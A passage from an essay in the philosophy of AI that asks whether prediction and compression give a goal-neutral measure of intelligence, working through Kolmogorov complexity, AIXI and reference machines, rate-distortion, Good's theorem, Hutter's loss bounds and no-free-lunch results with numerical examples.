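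It doesn't follow that such a model is unintelligent. Ma and Narayanan reach that conclusion because they include motivation in their definition, on the ground that accomplishing goals is a core part of intelligence, which Hawkins would dispute. Their motivation requirement is also quite weak, since they say that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. The human who gives the instructions can then supply the goals. If so, it is not clear why the same human couldn't use a pure predictor's forecasts to choose between actions, leaving the predictor with no goals at all.

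## Does measuring compression require a prior choice of what matters?

A file has a length only in some code, for some computer, and under some rule about what the decompressed copy has to get right. Each of these can change which of two compressors ranks higher. Compression can still seem to avoid the dispute over loss functions, because anyone can count the bytes in a file without deciding which mistakes are worse than others.

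### What a bit costs

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits. Suppose a weather station sends one report a day, and half of its days are dry, a quarter are wet, an eighth are foggy and an eighth are snowy. If the operator writes 0 for dry, 10 for wet, 110 for fog and 111 for snow, she uses an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits a day, compared with 2 if she used two bits for every report. No string is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each report ends.

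Short strings are in limited supply. If the receiver is to decode everything without ambiguity, the lengths have to satisfy the Kraft inequality:

Σ 2^(−length) ≤ 1, summed over all messages

The operator's lengths already add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so she can't shorten the string for fog without lengthening another. The most economical lengths follow from the probabilities:

length of x = −log₂ P(x)

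An outcome with probability 1/8 therefore takes 3 bits to encode. When the formula gives a fractional number of bits, a program can encode a long run of messages together and waste only a bit or two overall.

This length is the base-2 logarithmic loss of a forecaster who gave x the probability P(x). *Project Dynamics and Emergent Complexity* (2011), drawing on the statistician Peter Grünwald, explains that the length of a coded sequence likewise equals the total logarithmic loss of someone who predicts each item from the ones before it. So if a language model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, a compressor built on that model needs 3 bits to record it, and the model's total loss on a book is the size of the compressed book in bits.

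A code based on the wrong probabilities uses more bits than necessary. *Theory as data compression* (2026) gives the exact excess as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the operator moves to a place where all four kinds of weather are equally common and keeps her old code, she uses an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits a day, while a code suited to the new place would use 2.

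Anyone who ranks predictors by compression has therefore already chosen logarithmic loss over Brier loss. On the four floods, logarithmic loss put forecaster B ahead of forecaster A, while Brier loss put A ahead. Counting bits makes sense to someone who pays for disk space, because a bit costs the same to store whichever mistake caused it, but it is less obvious that the price of storage should decide which forecaster is more intelligent.

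### Which computer?

In these examples somebody had to supply the probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity uses computer programs instead. The complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A thousand random digits have a complexity of about 3,300 bits, because no program does much better than listing them. The decimals of π, Hutter's example, need only a fairly short program. No general method can compute K exactly, so in practice people use upper bounds, such as the size of the smallest archive anyone has made.

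The mathematician Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define a probability for every string. Imagine feeding a computer a program made up of coin tosses. The universal prior of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs are much more probable. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if some program generates a sequence of bits, the number of mistakes a predictor using the universal prior will make on it is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity.

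But a program is always a program for some machine. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. A machine is universal if it can run anything that any other computer can run, given a suitable translator. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every string x

The proof is that a short program for V will also run on U with a translator in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever the program prints.

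The constant can still reverse a ranking. Suppose V is U with the decimals of π built in. If a program starts with 0 and a number n, V prints the first n decimals of π, and if it starts with 1, V runs the rest as U would. The lengths below are invented but plausible.

| | Shortest program on U | Shortest program on V |
|---|---|---|
| First thousand decimals of π | 400 bits | 21 bits |
| 142857 repeated for a thousand digits | 100 bits | 101 bits |

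The repeating string is simpler on U, and the decimals of π are simpler on V. The theorem holds with a constant c of roughly 400, which is larger than the gap between the strings on either machine. Across all machines, c has no upper limit, because for any finite string someone could design a universal machine that prints it in response to a single bit. On a computer with the right gigabyte of Wikipedia built in, a one-bit entry would win the Hutter Prize. The contest avoids this by requiring the archive to unpack itself on an ordinary computer. Since the best archives take up around a hundred million bytes, differences between ordinary computers hardly affect the ranking.

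### A goal or a prior belief?

Choosing V instead of U raises the probability of those thousand decimals from about 2^(−400) to about 2^(−21). The choice looks like a belief about which strings are likely to turn up. Someone who hopes to see π and someone who dreads it could both expect it, and both would then have reason to use V, just as Alice and the farmer could agree about forecasters while disagreeing about rain. Evidence can also overrule the choice, as it can overrule a belief. The decimals of π begin 14159, so after a 1 and then a 4, a predictor based on V will give a high probability to another 1. If the next digit is 2, π is ruled out, and from then on the predictor's probabilities will be much like those of a predictor based on U.

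"Belief" isn't quite the right word for these priors either. Grünwald points out in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* that statisticians often put prior probabilities on models they know to be false, which would be odd if the probabilities expressed beliefs. He treats such priors as tools for describing data briefly. The minimum description length principle, which he defends, is to choose the theory that minimizes the number of bits needed to state the theory plus the number needed to state the data with its help. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls this a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

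Critics have called the minimum description length principle arbitrary because it depends on the code. Grünwald answers that when there are only finitely many well-behaved models to compare, the theory determines which code to use and treats the models alike. With infinitely many models, any code has to favour some of them. This is because the Kraft inequality requires the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords to be at most 1, so infinitely many codewords cannot have the same length. A standard code for whole numbers uses about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k, so 1 takes one bit and 1,024 takes 21. Using this code favours small numbers even if the user has no preference for them.

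Choosing a machine is thus closer to making a bet than to adopting a goal. The critic can still say that people's interests affect which bets they build into their tools, and a geometer might well want a machine with π built in. But that only gives π a short description on her machine, and a compressor she tests there need not have any goal involving circles.

### Machines that reverse a ranking of agents

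The choice of reference machine is a much bigger problem for Legg and Hutter's definition, which mentions goals, than for compression. Their measure Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), so it also depends on a reference machine, but it has no invariance theorem.

Hutter's AIXI is an idealized agent that uses the universal prior to predict the results of its actions and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It gets the top score on Υ if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. But for any behaviour that a program can produce, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that can trap AIXI in that behaviour. In the case of doing nothing, the most probable environment by far on this machine is one that behaves normally for as long as the agent does nothing, and gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. If AIXI uses this machine,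 it will do nothing unless it expects doing nothing to earn less than some tiny amount ε. It can't discover that the penalty doesn't exist, because everything it sees while doing nothing fits both the normal environment and the one with the penalty.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine used in the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that for some machines AIXI scores at most ε out of 1, while other agents score at least 1 − ε. For other machines, an agent that does nothing comes within ε of the highest possible score. They therefore call Legg–Hutter intelligence "highly subjective".

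The bad machines are hard to exclude. One idea is to accept a machine only if a short program can make it imitate an ordinary one. But the machine with the threat passes this test, because it needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits when ε is a thousandth. We could also require a short program that makes the ordinary machine imitate the candidate, but someone would still have to decide which machine is ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid that decision by weighting machines by the length of the programs they need to simulate one another, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

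Pure prediction avoids the worst of this problem. Suppose that AIXI gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and that the threat makes it follow a rule that is right on only a third of the bits. It then does worse than random guessing, which is right half the time. But if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it. Similarly, a compressor's guesses don't affect which digit comes next, so a bad prior adds only a limited number of bits to the compressed length and eventually stops mattering. Legg and Hutter thought passive prediction was too easy a test, but only a passive predictor's score is fairly insensitive to the choice of machine.

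### Simplicity and vocabulary

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that simplicity could not be objective on any machine. In his formal system, a fact is the set of states of the world in which it holds. A vocabulary is a collection of facts, and a statement is simpler the fewer of them it uses. Suppose there are four possible states, and a language has a word A for "state 1, 2 or 4" and a word B for "state 1, 3 or 4". Saying that the world is in state 1 or 4 takes both words. If the language adds a word C for "state 1 or 4", one word is enough. In a language with a word for every set of states, one word would be enough for anything, so all statements would be equally simple.

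Simpler theories tend to predict better, and Bennett thinks this is because they are often weak. A statement's weakness is the number of more detailed statements it leaves open. A theory that rules out less has a better chance of still being right about new cases. He reports that in earlier experiments, systems that chose weak hypotheses generalized between 110 and 500 per cent better than systems that chose short ones. Languages with a limited vocabulary often have short expressions for weak statements, so weakness can make a theory both shorter and better at predicting.

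The last part of Bennett's argument matters most for the critic. He suggests that weak statements have short forms because goal-directed processes made the languages. Engineers design a programming language for some purpose, and natural selection favours organisms that can cope with many situations. If he is right, some purpose lies behind every useful measure of length. But his case for this step is brief and partly speculative. The purposes he mentions also belong to engineers, or loosely to natural selection, and a compressor needn't share them.

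Weakness seems to have the same problem. Bennett counts the statements that a given vocabulary can express, so "it is a bird" leaves more open in a language with many words for birds than in a language with only one. He also assumes that every task a vocabulary can express is equally likely, which he regards as impartial. But giving every task the same weight is still a way of weighting them, and a different vocabulary would produce different tasks.

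### Which errors matter?

A lossless compressor must reproduce the original file exactly, so it has to preserve a spelling mistake in a footnote as accurately as the date of a battle. Much of a lossless score can therefore depend on details nobody cares about. Suppose a photograph has a million pixels of 8 bits each, and the last 2 bits of each pixel are random camera noise. On average, no lossless compressor can then get the picture below 2 million bits, however well it captures what the picture shows.

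Lossy compressors, such as those that make JPEG images, save space by returning something close to the original. The engineer Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory describes how few bits are enough for a given amount of damage. It needs a distortion function d, which assigns a number to the harm of receiving x̂ when the original was x. The best compressor then minimizes:

R + λD, where R = I(X; X̂) and D is the average of d(X, X̂)

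Here I(X; X̂), the mutual information between original and copy, is the number of bits the copy conveys about the original. The parameter λ sets how many bits are worth using to avoid a unit of damage. The theory works for a very wide range of functions d, and the user has to supply one.

Suppose a hospital wants to compress a million-pixel chest X-ray to 200 kilobytes, and two programs produce files of that size. The X-ray contains a faint spot, possibly a tumour, which covers 100 pixels and is 10 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it. Program P smooths the spot away and has an average squared error of 4 over the rest of the image. Program Q keeps the spot exactly but blurs the ribs, so its average squared error over the rest of the image is 5.

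| | Average squared error per pixel | Spot visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Program P | 4.01 | No |
| Program Q | 5.00 | Yes |

P is better if distortion is measured by squared error, because the spot covers only a ten-thousandth of the picture. A radiologist looking for cancer would choose Q, and a surgeon looking for a cracked rib might choose P. Both files have the same number of bits, so we can't choose between them by description length.

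Lossless compression is the special case in which a perfect copy has zero distortion and any other copy has infinite distortion. Its supporters have also chosen a distortion function, but theirs has the advantage of not requiring agreement on what the X-ray is for.

Grünwald describes a method, going back to Kolmogorov, that tries to separate what matters from what doesn't without reference to anyone's purposes. Among the theories that give the shortest total description of the data, it picks the shortest. This theory contains all the structure in the data, and whatever it leaves out looks like random noise. A sender can then transmit only the theory, and the receiver can use it to generate data that look the same. This would work well for a photograph of sand. But if the data were an email containing a randomly generated password, the password would count as noise, and the receiver would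 get a different, equally typical password that wouldn't work.

### How people and language models sort things

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to concepts such as "bird", a word that compresses information about thousands of species. They wanted to know whether language models balance compression against meaning as people do. To find out, they digitized three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people had judged how good an example of a category each item was. The data covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and fruit.

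They then extracted each item's embedding, the list of numbers with which a model represents a word, from more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. The clustering algorithm k-means sorted the items into as many groups as people had used. These groups matched the human categories far better than chance. On a scale where 0 means a chance match and 1 a perfect match, the average was about 0.45 for the models' input layers and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as models a hundred times its size.

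The models did less well within categories. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues compared such ratings with how close each item's embedding was to its category's embedding, and for most models the correlation was below 0.2.

To compare the overall balance, they gave each way of grouping the items a score, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

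The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items, two groups of four reveal 1 bit and eight groups of one reveal 3 bits. The second term measures how spread out the groups are in the embedding space, and β sets its weight. With β = 1, the models' groups had lower scores than the human categories for every number of groups tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that look inefficient but may help them reason flexibly.

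The result depends on what counts as distortion. In a related method, the information bottleneck, the researcher names an outside variable and keeps only information about it. Shani and colleagues explain that they had no such variable and used distances in the embedding space instead. The 1970s studies recorded people's ratings but no embeddings, so the human categories had to be scored using a model's distances. K-means chooses its groups to keep those squared distances small, so the human categories were unlikely to score better.

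Which grouping scores better also depends on β. If one grouping takes 2 bits with a spread of 1.5, and another takes 3 bits with a spread of 0.2, the second is better at β = 1 (3.2 against 3.5), but the first is better at β = 0.5 (2.75 against 3.1). A cook's grouping of tomatoes with vegetables might score badly at every β and still be more useful for cooking than a botanist's grouping of them with fruit. The finding about robins and penguins is more informative because it compares the models with what people said.

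### Turning a goal into a code length

If the choice of distortion lets people's purposes into lossy compression, one might hope that lossless code length at least keeps them out. Grünwald's work shows that it needn't. His tutorial includes a familiar case. Suppose a function h predicts a quantity y from x, and its errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ². The code length of n observations, in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits), is then:

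−ln P = (1/2σ²) × Σ (y − h(x))² + (n/2) × ln(2πσ²)

For a fixed σ the last term is the same for every h, so the function with the smallest squared error is also the one that gives the shortest code. Grünwald (1999), in *Viewing All Models as "Probabilistic"*, generalized this step. Given any loss function L and a positive number b, define:

P(y) = exp(−b × L(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−b × L(y)) over all possible y

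Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The code length of y is −ln P(y) = b × L(y) + ln Z, so ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by code length, as long as Z is the same for everything being ranked. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) use the same exponential to turn a training loss into probabilities for a model's parameters.

For example, suppose a post office wants a program that misreads as few handwritten digits as possible. Its loss is 1 for each misread digit and 0 otherwise. If b is about 4.5, the code gives the program's answer a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine digits 0.01. Encoding the correct digit then takes 0.14 bits when the program is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong. Encoding 100 digits takes 46 bits with a program that makes 5 mistakes and 66 bits with one that makes 8, compared with 332 bits for writing the digits out. The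 program that makes the fewest mistakes is therefore also the one that compresses the digits most.

Even a goal unrelated to prediction can take this form. Suppose someone wants her room to stay at 20 degrees. Her loss is the squared difference between the temperature and 20, and with b = 1/2 this gives a code in which a reading of 20 has the shortest string, a reading of 21 takes 0.7 bits more and a reading of 17 takes 6.5 bits more. The thermostat that produces the shortest temperature record best does what she wants. The probabilities in this code represent her preferences rather than her forecasts, since she might well expect the room to be at 17. Researchers on active inference deliberately treat an agent's preferences as probabilities in this way.

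Z must meet two conditions. It must be finite, which rules out a goal such as making as much money as possible if there is no limit to how much one can make. It must also be the same for every candidate, and for some losses it isn't. Under Brier loss with b = 1, Z is 1.56 for a forecast of 0.5 and 1.37 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The code therefore adds about 0.13 units more to the cautious forecaster's score than to the confident one's. One can restore the Brier ranking by leaving some strings unused, so that the total in the Kraft inequality falls below 1, but the code is then longer than it needs to be, which makes it an odd way to measure compression.

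The translation can also fail as a method of learning. Grünwald reports that he and John Langford found cases in which choosing a classifier by description length, with a loss based on counting mistakes, keeps selecting one that is too complicated, however much data there is. Modified versions avoid this but no longer correspond naturally to a code. In the blog discussion *Follow-up on Cherkassky's Comments*, Grünwald says only that codes play a fundamental role in "many (not all)" problems of learning from data.

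A defender of compression can answer the thermostat example. Entrants in the Hutter Prize look for a better code for fixed data, whereas the thermostat has a fixed code and changes the data. It seems fair to call only the first "compression". The post office example still counts as compression, however, because its digits are fixed and only the programs differ. So using the word "compression" doesn't show that a definition is free of goals, and one has to check where the data and the code came from. The construction also doesn't show that every code length presupposes a goal. Grünwald's formula turns many goals into code lengths, but somebody could measure a file in bytes without starting from any such goal.

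### Useful structure

Boris Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposed a definition that includes compression and states the additional standard openly. He starts from the fact that crystals, hurricanes and flames create order without being intelligent. What they lack, he thinks, is internal structure that helps them to predict and control what matters to them. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability, with limited resources, to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure" across a range of environments. His measure of useful structure is:

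C_u = I(M; Z | H)

M is the system's internal state, H is what it has sensed and done so far, and Z stands for the future conditions that matter for its survival or its goal. The formula gives the number of bits that M adds about Z beyond what the recent history already reveals. Djordjevic writes that the criterion for what matters is "a parameter of the framework" and cannot come from physics alone. It may be survival for organisms and a goal that people specify for artificial systems.

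He illustrates the measure with three simple agents. Each sees two random bits, z and n, and only z determines which action keeps it going. The rule learner stores z, the lookup table stores both bits, and the noise memoriser stores n. The last column here shows what would happen if n were the bit that mattered.

| | Bits stored | Useful bits if z matters | Useful bits if n matters |
|---|---|---|---|
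| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Djordjevic also divides each agent's useful bits by the minimum energy it must use to erase memory during training. That minimum is 16 units for the rule learner and 24 for the lookup table, which gives them 0.0625 and 0.0417 useful bits per unit respectively. In simulations with more irrelevant bits, the rule learner succeeded in every environment, the lookup table in 54 per cent and the noise memoriser in none.

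These numbers illustrate the definition but don't test it, because the usefulness figures follow directly from deciding that z matters. Djordjevic, who founded an AI infrastructure company and is the paper's only author, acknowledges that nobody yet has a general way to estimate C_u. He suggests testing whether C_u predicts adaptation to new situations better than a system's size or energy use does.

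His definition is plainly goal-relative, since the ranking of the rule learner and the noise memoriser reverses when n matters instead of z. But neither agent has to want anything for the ranking to reverse. When users set the criterion for an artificial system, the system can have a great deal of useful structure for a goal that only the users have.

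## Can one standard of prediction or compression serve every goal?

A defender of the goal-free definitions can grant that accuracy and description length are goals in form, but reply that this does little harm because almost everyone has a use for accurate forecasts. Whether that is right depends on how much rankings of predictors change with the goal. A ranking is goal-relative if it can change when the goal changes, and goal-neutral if it stays the same, or nearly so, across a wide range of goals. Djordjevic's ranking of the rule learner above the noise memoriser was goal-relative, since it reversed when a different bit mattered. Learner C's lead over learner A was goal-neutral within its two tests, since C had gained more at both chess and navigation. If most rankings of predictors are like C's lead over A, defining intelligence as prediction sets a standard of success but favours hardly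 any goal over another.

Accurate prediction doesn't serve a few goals. The owner of a joke shop wants inaccurate thermometers, and a filmgoer doesn't want to know the ending. But these people care about the forecast itself. Someone who wants a particular outcome in the world can use accurate forecasts whatever that outcome is, and even a gambler trying to lose all his money at the races needs to know which horses are slow.

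### When more information is better for everyone

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational person never expects to do worse by collecting free information before deciding. The idea is older. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had it in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson came close to it in a 1931 paper.

The proof is short. Let e stand for the possible results of looking, and U(a | e) for the expected value of action a if the result is e. Then the best she can expect is:

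if she doesn't look: the maximum over a of Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

if she looks first: Σ P(e) × (the maximum over a of U(a | e))

If she doesn't look, she has to choose one action for all the results. If she looks, she can choose a different action for each result or keep the one she would have chosen without looking, so the second number can't be smaller than the first.

Alice's umbrella is an example. With the umbrella, her payoff was −1 in rain and −2 on a dry day. Without it, her payoff was −4 in rain and 0 on a dry day. If the chance of rain is a half, she expects −1.5 with the umbrella and −2 without, so she takes it. Suppose she then gets a free forecast that is right four times out of five. When the forecast is rain, she takes the umbrella and expects −1.2. When the forecast is dry, she leaves it at home and expects −0.8. She gets each forecast half the time, so her average payoff is −1,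 which is 0.5 better than without the forecast.

The farmer who gains 10 whenever it rains also expects to be 0.5 better off. A neighbour who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1 neither gains nor loses, since she takes it whatever the forecast. Good's result is about what Alice should expect beforehand, so the forecast can still do harm on a particular day. One day in ten, the forecast is dry and Alice gets wet.

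Good assumed that she learns something for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a dark shape that may or may not be a cloud. But the proof also depends on other assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the conclusion is "clearly false" as a general claim. Looking must cost no money and have no other drawbacks, such as a spoiled film. She must be able to trust herself to reason well about what she learns. And looking must not affect anything that determines how well her actions turn out.

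That last requirement can fail because of other people. Suppose two farmers each own a barn worth 100, and they know that a flood will destroy one of the two, with equal probability. If they agree to share the loss, each is certain to lose 50. But if a free forecast first tells them both which barn will be destroyed, the farmer with the safe barn has no reason to agree. So before the forecast, each faces an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, and a farmer who dislikes risk would pay to prevent the forecast.

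Apart from such cases, Good's theorem gives a goal-neutral ranking of some forecasters. If one forecaster knows everything another knows and more, and both reason properly, everyone should prefer the first. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed more generally that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first. If adding noise to either source can't imitate the other, each is better than the other for at least one decision.

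It is easy to find two kinds of forecast that people with different goals would rank differently. Suppose one weather service reports only whether there will be a storm, and another reports only whether there will be any rain at all. A sailor who can cope with drizzle prefers the first, while a house painter, whose work is ruined by any rain, prefers the second.

### One predictor for any loss

Alice already knew how reliable her forecast was, but a learner has to find out the probabilities from experience. The defender has a more powerful theorem for this case. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers a predictor that observes a sequence, such as wet and dry days, from an unknown source. The predictor starts with a class of candidate sources and gives each a positive weight. Its forecast is the weighted average of the candidates'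 forecasts. After each day, it raises the weights of the candidates that gave a high probability to what happened and lowers the others.

For example, if one candidate gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, another gives it 0.2, and the two start with equal weights, the first forecast is 0.5. After one wet day, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the forecast is 0.68. After a second wet day, the forecast is about 0.76.

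A goal enters only when someone uses the forecast to choose an action. In Hutter's example, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. Someone with these losses should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 1/8, whereas Alice's threshold was 2/5. If the forecast is 0.3, this person takes an umbrella and Alice doesn't, and both are using the forecast correctly.

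Hutter compares the total expected loss of someone who uses this predictor, L, with the loss L* of someone who knows the true source. Each loss is between 0 and 1 per day. He proves that

L − L* ≤ 2D + 2 × √(L* × D), where D ≤ ln(1/w)

and w is the weight that the true source had at the start. If w was about one in 22,000, then D is at most 10. Over 10,000 days in which the informed person loses 1,000, the learner loses at most 220 more, so her daily loss is at most 0.122 compared with 0.1. Over a million days the extra is at most 2,020, and the daily figures are 0.102 and 0.1. The gap per day shrinks toward zero for any table of losses between 0 and 1.

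The learner may still need a lot of experience. Hutter describes a game in which a dealer has two six-sided dice and throws one of them each round. Black covers two faces of the first die and four faces of the second, and the remaining faces are white. A hidden rule determines which die he throws. Players bet 3 dollars on a colour and get back 5 if they are right. Someone who knows the rule wins two thirds of the time and makes an average profit of a third of a dollar per round. By Hutter's bound, if the shortest program for the rule takes 20 bits, the learner is in profit after at most about 4,600 rounds.

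D is the expected excess length, in natural units, of a code based on the predictor's probabilities, which connects this result to compression. Hutter also shows that the extra loss on a single day is at most √(2d), where d is that day's extra code length. If a predictor's code is only 0.005 units too long each day, it therefore adds at most 0.1 a day to its user's loss, whatever the user wants. A nearly optimal compressor is thus nearly optimal for every user, which is probably the best reason for treating description length as a general standard.

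An upper limit on the damage from a bad forecast does not show which of two forecasts will do less damage, though. In the earlier example, where the true probability was 0.1, a forecast of 0.25 wasted less code length than a forecast of 0.01. But suppose the event is a flood that would cost a town 100, and a barrier costs 20. The town should build only if the chance of a flood is above 0.2. The forecast of 0.25 would lead it to spend 20 to save an expected 10, while the forecast of 0.01 would lead it, correctly, not to build. A second town, whose barrier costs 5, should build, but the forecast of 0.01 would lead it not to.

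So the ranking of two mediocre predictors can still depend on the goal, but the theorem limits how much the difference between them can matter once both are good. The theorem also doesn't rank learners that start with different weights, since all of them eventually do well if they gave the true source some weight. Hutter proves that no other predictor does at least as well as such a learner for every candidate source and better for at least one, but he points out that this holds for any positive weights. He recommends weights that halve with every extra bit in a source's shortest description, and admits that his argument for them is "more of a bootstrap argument", because he had already used simplicity to decide which weights to consider.

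### What the guarantee needs

The true source has to be in the class, or at least close to something in it. If the class contains only sources with probabilities 0.01 and 0.25, and the true probability is 0.1, nearly all the weight ends up on 0.25, because that candidate gives the shorter code. If the towns follow this prediction, the first will wrongly build its barrier every year and the second will make the right choice every year, and more data won't change this. When the class contains nothing close to the true source, learning by code length settles on a candidate that is best for some goals and bad for others.

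Hutter shows that small gaps matter less. If some candidate's total extra code length never exceeds a constant c, the limit on D rises only by c. He also thinks the condition is harmless if the class is large enough. A class that contains every source a computer could simulate also contains all valid physical theories, at least to any desired accuracy.

But a class that large makes another condition harder to meet. The theorem ignores the time and memory that computing takes, and nobody can compute the weighted average over all those sources exactly. We can approximate it ever more closely, but we can't know in advance how close a given approximation is. Real predictors have limited time and memory, so they have to leave things out. If a small device has room for either a tide table or a train timetable, and each would save the same number of bits, the two versions are equally good compressors,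 but a sailor would prefer the one with the tide table and a commuter the one with the timetable.

*Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) argues more generally that any compression result is relative to the distribution of the data, how finely the system observes it, the model, the system's interface with its environment and the limit on computing. It calls this relativity "a feature, not a nuisance", because systems always work under some such conditions. That is reasonable for measuring a system in use, but awkward for anyone who wants one number for intelligence in general. Wang would say that a system without such limits wouldn't be showing intelligence at all.

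Bounds of this form also require losses to have a ceiling, so they don't apply to a person who could be ruined by a single mistake, which many good days can't offset. Finally, predictions must not influence what they predict. A forecast of a bank failure, for example, can start a run on the bank. Once actions affect the sequence, choosing the smallest expected loss each day may no longer be the best policy, and a bad starting weight can trap an agent permanently, as it did with AIXI.

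### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 are often summarized as the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good on average. That seems to contradict all this, but whether it does depends on what the average is taken over.

After three dry days, someone has to forecast whether each of the next three will be wet or dry, one day at a time. There are eight ways these days could turn out. A person who always says "dry" makes no mistakes in one of the eight, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one, which averages 1.5. A person who always says "wet" gets the same figures, and so does anyone who follows any other rule. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that every algorithm suffers each level of error in as many possible situations as any other algorithm does.

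The average is therefore over possible worlds, with the loss held fixed. The theorems don't show that people with different goals should rank predictors differently, so they don't directly support the critic. They do show that Hutter's guarantee depends on an assumption about the world. If the class contains every sequence of n wet and dry days and gives them equal weight, then ln(1/w) is about 0.69n. The guarantee then allows the learner to fall behind by more than n, but nobody can lose more than n in n days, so it rules nothing out. Hutter noticed this, and one of his proofs contains a version of the no-free-lunch argument.

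Giving equal weight to every sequence amounts to assuming that the past tells us nothing about the future, even though it sounds impartial. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is impossible under that assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) defines an algorithm's expected loss relative to a distribution over problems, so equal weighting is one choice among many. If we instead give half the probability to three more dry days and spread the other half equally over all eight possible sequences, "always dry" makes 0.75 mistakes on average and "always wet" makes 2.25.

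Someone who prefers the second weighting relies on the belief that weather has patterns. Alice and the farmer can both hold that belief, and the critic needs it too, since nobody can pursue a goal by planning if the past is no guide. So the no-free-lunch theorems show that any ranking of learners depends on a belief about what the world is like, but such a belief is not a goal.

Whether the no-free-lunch theorems hold depends on the loss function. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) starts from a formula in which how well an algorithm generalizes depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real world, and the theorems follow from this formula only under extra conditions on the loss function. The wet and dry example met these conditions because every guess was wrong in the same number of cases. Suppose instead that a river is equally likely to be at level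 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the squared error. Always guessing 1 then has an average penalty of 2/3, while always guessing 0 has an average penalty of 5/3. Similarly, if rain and dry days are equally likely, a person who always gives rain a probability of 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25 every day, while a person who is always certain averages 0.5.

With these losses, some predictors do better than others even when the average covers all possible worlds equally. This does little to support the prediction view, however, because the winners in both cases pick a cautious answer and never learn anything.

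### From many goals back to prediction

Hutter's theorem shows that good predictions can serve many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the converse, that a system can't serve many goals without a good predictive model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions in each. The probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can see which state it is in, and there is some way to get from any state to any other.

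The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They don't assume anything about how the agent works inside, or that it has consistent preferences. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can then work out an estimate of P whose error is at most:

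√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The tester offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which it attempts. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The tester asks it either to turn left and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or to turn right and have it open more than k times. If the robot is good at reaching goals, it turns right when k is 14 or less and left when k is 15 or more, because at 15 the door becomes more likely to open at most k times than more than k times. From the switch at 15 out of 50, the tester can infer the figure of 30 per cent without asking the robot for a forecast, and the robot may have no separate part that makes forecasts. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 for goals of depth 50 and 0.05 for goals of depth 200.

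Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each of their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

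This gives defenders of the prediction view a good answer to the charge that they have merely picked a goal they like. If anyone who is good at enough different goals must have an accurate model of the environment, then the model's accuracy has a special status that the share of vowels or the accuracy of Tuesday's forecasts lacks.

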